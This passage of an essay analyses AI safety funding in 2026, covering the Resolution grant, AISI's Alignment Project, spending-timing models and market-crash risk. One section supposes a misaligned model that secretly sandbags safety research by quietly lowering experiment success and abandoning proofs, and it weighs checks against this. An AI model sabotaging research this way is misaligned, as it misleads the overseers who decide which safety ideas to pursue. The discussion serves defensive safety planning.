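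Making funding conditional on results would push the group towards projects that look successful quickly, which is Wentworth's complaint about short grants. The harder test should come when Resolution asks for more money. At launch, it planned to raise $100–150 million, then at least ten times as much if it could show that many automated investigations were working in parallel. The first grant therefore partly pays for evidence on whether this works, and its value depends on funders being willing to refuse the larger request.

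Failure at Resolution would be more informative than it was at MIRI, where the research from 2017 to 2020 stayed private. Resolution will publish its results unless they could be dangerous, and it considers evidence that alignment is hard a useful product. One reason it gives for staying outside the AI companies is "We might need to yell". The grant therefore has some value in what Anthropic calls the pessimistic scenario, as well as in the intermediate one.

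Coefficient Giving confirmed Irving's grant six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve another grant, $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs the approval of just one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. These are quick decisions for a field where experts disagree as sharply as they did over formally verified systems in the IAPS survey. But Irving's record had long been public, so the funder already knew much about him before the first conversation.

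### Sixty smaller bets

UK AISI's Alignment Project spreads its money much more widely. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and chose 60 after expert review. Total funding reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

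The grant recipients include economists studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, and physicists at Stanford testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Few of them would have joined a new laboratory in Berkeley, but a small grant can bring a professor who already has a salary, students and a good idea into AI safety research.

AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, and then some of its members left to start Resolution, so people with inside experience of small grants chose to build something large. They haven't given up on small grants, since Resolution will pass on a little of its money to outside researchers.

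At 2026 prices, the $160 million could have bought any of the following:

| Alternative | Approximate cost | How many $160M would buy |
|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project's total funding | $36M | 4.4 |
| Redwood Research's expansion over two years | $70M | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI's renewal for three years | $68M | 2.4 |
| The first grant for Tsimerman's institute | $10M | 16 |

Coefficient Giving funded the last three anyway, so the opportunity cost is the proposals it turns down, some of which the foundation says are good.

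Copying the Alignment Project four times would also be harder than it looks. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 funded projects, the average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would then cost about $25 million. To spend the remaining $135 million on grants of that size, a donor would have to fund more than 220 of the roughly 700 applications that AISI rejected at the first stage. Some of those were probably good, and later rounds will bring new ones, but the average quality of funded projects would surely fall.

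However, sixty separate teams are less likely to fail for the same reason. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If the ten projects are instead in one organisation, they might all need automated research to work in time, which we can assume has a 50% chance. If each project then has a 10% chance of success when automated research works and none when it doesn't, the average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 33%. To bring it back to 40%, daily contact between the teams would have to raise each project's chance from 10% to 15%, which would be a large effect, though not an implausible one.

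Resolution thinks that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and worries that its own could narrow in the same way. It will therefore give its research directors a lot of freedom to choose their topics and staff.

The comparison so far has overstated what the grant buys by counting Resolution's entire output. Irving and the others were already working on alignment, and most would presumably have carried on without it. The money buys extra researchers, computing power and whatever they gain by working together, minus the work those people would have done elsewhere. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It pays well above the usual rates in non-profits and universities, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, such as many of those in the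 fellowships that Garg counted. If it hires five senior people who would have trained twenty newcomers, the losses will include projects that never start.

### Whether AI will do the research

Resolution's plan, like Leike's, depends on AI doing much of the research. In its launch statement, Resolution admits that models can't yet do all of it. They can prove theorems and run well-specified experiments, but somebody has to decide which ones are worth the effort. People learn that judgement through long experience and close mentoring, and Resolution thought models certainly had less of it than the best researchers. It therefore plans to start with people and AI agents working back and forth, much as programmers already do with coding agents. It also wants to collect data on its researchers' choices so that models can learn better judgement from them.

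A model that chose experiments better than any person would still have only part of that judgement, because it could pick excellent experiments to answer a question that doesn't matter. Irving's group says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

The parts that people still do would also limit how much AI could speed up the research. Suppose choosing the problems and checking the answers takes a fifth of the time, and people still have to do both at their current speed. If AI does the rest sixteen times as fast, the whole process becomes only four times as fast, and even a much faster AI could not make it more than five times as fast.

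*Resolution* argues that the key is to distinguish real progress from apparent progress, and it acknowledges that models might become misaligned before they can do safety research well. A misaligned model might do worse work without disclosing it.

If a model used for safety research secretly caused failures, it would mislead the people deciding what to try next. Research might also take twice as many attempts, but a funder could pay for those. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team drops an idea after ten failed attempts, and each attempt at a sound idea has a 20% chance of success. The team will wrongly drop a sound idea 11% of the time. If the model secretly lowers the chance to 10%, the team will drop it 35% of the time and will probably conclude that the problem is less tractable than it is, because the model it used to test the idea distorted the results.

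Formal proofs offer some protection, because a computer can check a proof even if the model that wrote it can't be trusted. But they don't help when a model gives up on a proof it could have found, since that looks the same as honest failure. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from a different company, which should help unless both models have the same doubts. Researchers could also give a model the same task twice, once described as safety research and once neutrally, and compare the results. Resolution itself isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming, because mistakes in judgement are hard to catch. It cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues.

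### Spending now or later

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for hurrying. The first is that AI may transform the world within a few years, though the funder thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if the change took longer. The second is that organisations need time to grow, so money today is worth more than money in two years.

Suppose a group of 20 researchers can at most double in size each year, and superintelligence is three years away. If the money comes now, the group has 40 people in the first year, 80 in the second and 160 in the third, or 280 researcher-years. If the money comes two years late, the group has 20, 20 and 40, or 80 researcher-years. No amount of money in the third year can make up the difference. But the whole field can't grow that fast if every group recruits from the same small pool.

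The philosopher Toby Ord set out the older case for patience in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord expected the work to take decades. He argued that the details of a distant danger are hard to foresee, so early research on them may address the wrong problem. The work worth doing early includes choosing a direction, improving one's skills, recruiting others, and starting research that has to be done in sequence. Ord therefore suggested a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more research on particular risks. That decade ended in 2024, so someone who accepted his argument when it appeared could support the direct spending of 2026 without changing their mind.

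While Ord wrote about labour, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled money in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, a funder can invest its capital or spend it on research and influence, which build up over time but also go out of date. The funder doesn't know when human-level AI will arrive, and chooses the spending plan that gives the best chance of being ready. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%.

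A much simpler model shows why the deadline matters so much. Suppose each year's spending has logarithmic returns, the chance that AI arrives is the same every year, and any money left when it arrives is worthless. The best plan is to spend a share of the fund each year equal to that chance. A funder should therefore spend 25% a year if they expect to wait four years on average, 10% (Berger's figure) if they expect to wait ten, and 3% if they expect to wait 33. The return on investments doesn't affect these rates, because a higher return makes saving more worthwhile but also reduces the saving needed to fund the same later work.

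Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks a similar question about how a laboratory should divide its computing power among making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so Gan's baseline plan shifts more computing power from customers to safety research early on. The plan cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The size of these reductions depends on an assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody knows.

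Gan also finds that committing computing power before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. That exception could easily apply to research on automating research.

### Money or people

All of this depends on whether money can buy more research. By most accounts in 2026, skilled people were scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for an average of $17–33 million. With so little time per dollar, they will tend to favour large grants to people they already know, whether or not those are the best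 grants.

Ord's advice to build up the field suits a shortage of researchers. Training a researcher takes years, so a donor who waits until good projects are short of staff is too late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money is the scarce resource, and its recommendations are sound only if spending more in a year produces more research that year.

Automation could make money the limit again. If AI agents can do most of the work, a team of 50 could spend a billion dollars on computing power. A donor who believes this has a reason to hire people now, because they take time to learn to work together, and to save some of the computing budget for later models that will use it better. Resolution's grant roughly follows this plan, since part of the $52 million is held back until the group needs the computing power. A donor who doubts that automated research can be trusted should put less emphasis on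 computing and pay to train more people instead.

### If AI shares crash

Saving has another risk, because much of the money is tied up in AI companies. Austin Chen, co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, asked several people for a strategy meeting in October 2026 how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One respondent had an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher if anything.

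If the new charitable assets fell by 80%, from $370 billion to $74 billion, Berger's $37 billion a year would become $7.4 billion. A 10% chance of this lowers the expected total by only 8%, but the funders would all lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large safety donor, are also heavily exposed to AI, so a group that lost one funder might find the others cutting back too.

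Another person who replied thought this might be fine, because money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. But with logarithmic returns, if safety spending fell by 80%, the next dollar would do five times as much good. It would be worth less only if the danger that research could still reduce had fallen by more than 80%. Chen pointed out that a crash needn't mean AI had stalled, since a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. The danger would then remain, with much less money to deal with it.

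A crash that did slow AI down would most help research that takes a long time, but it could also leave Resolution's theorists with ten years to work and no funding. Donors can guard against this by selling some of their AI shares while prices are high and setting the proceeds aside for grants they have already promised.
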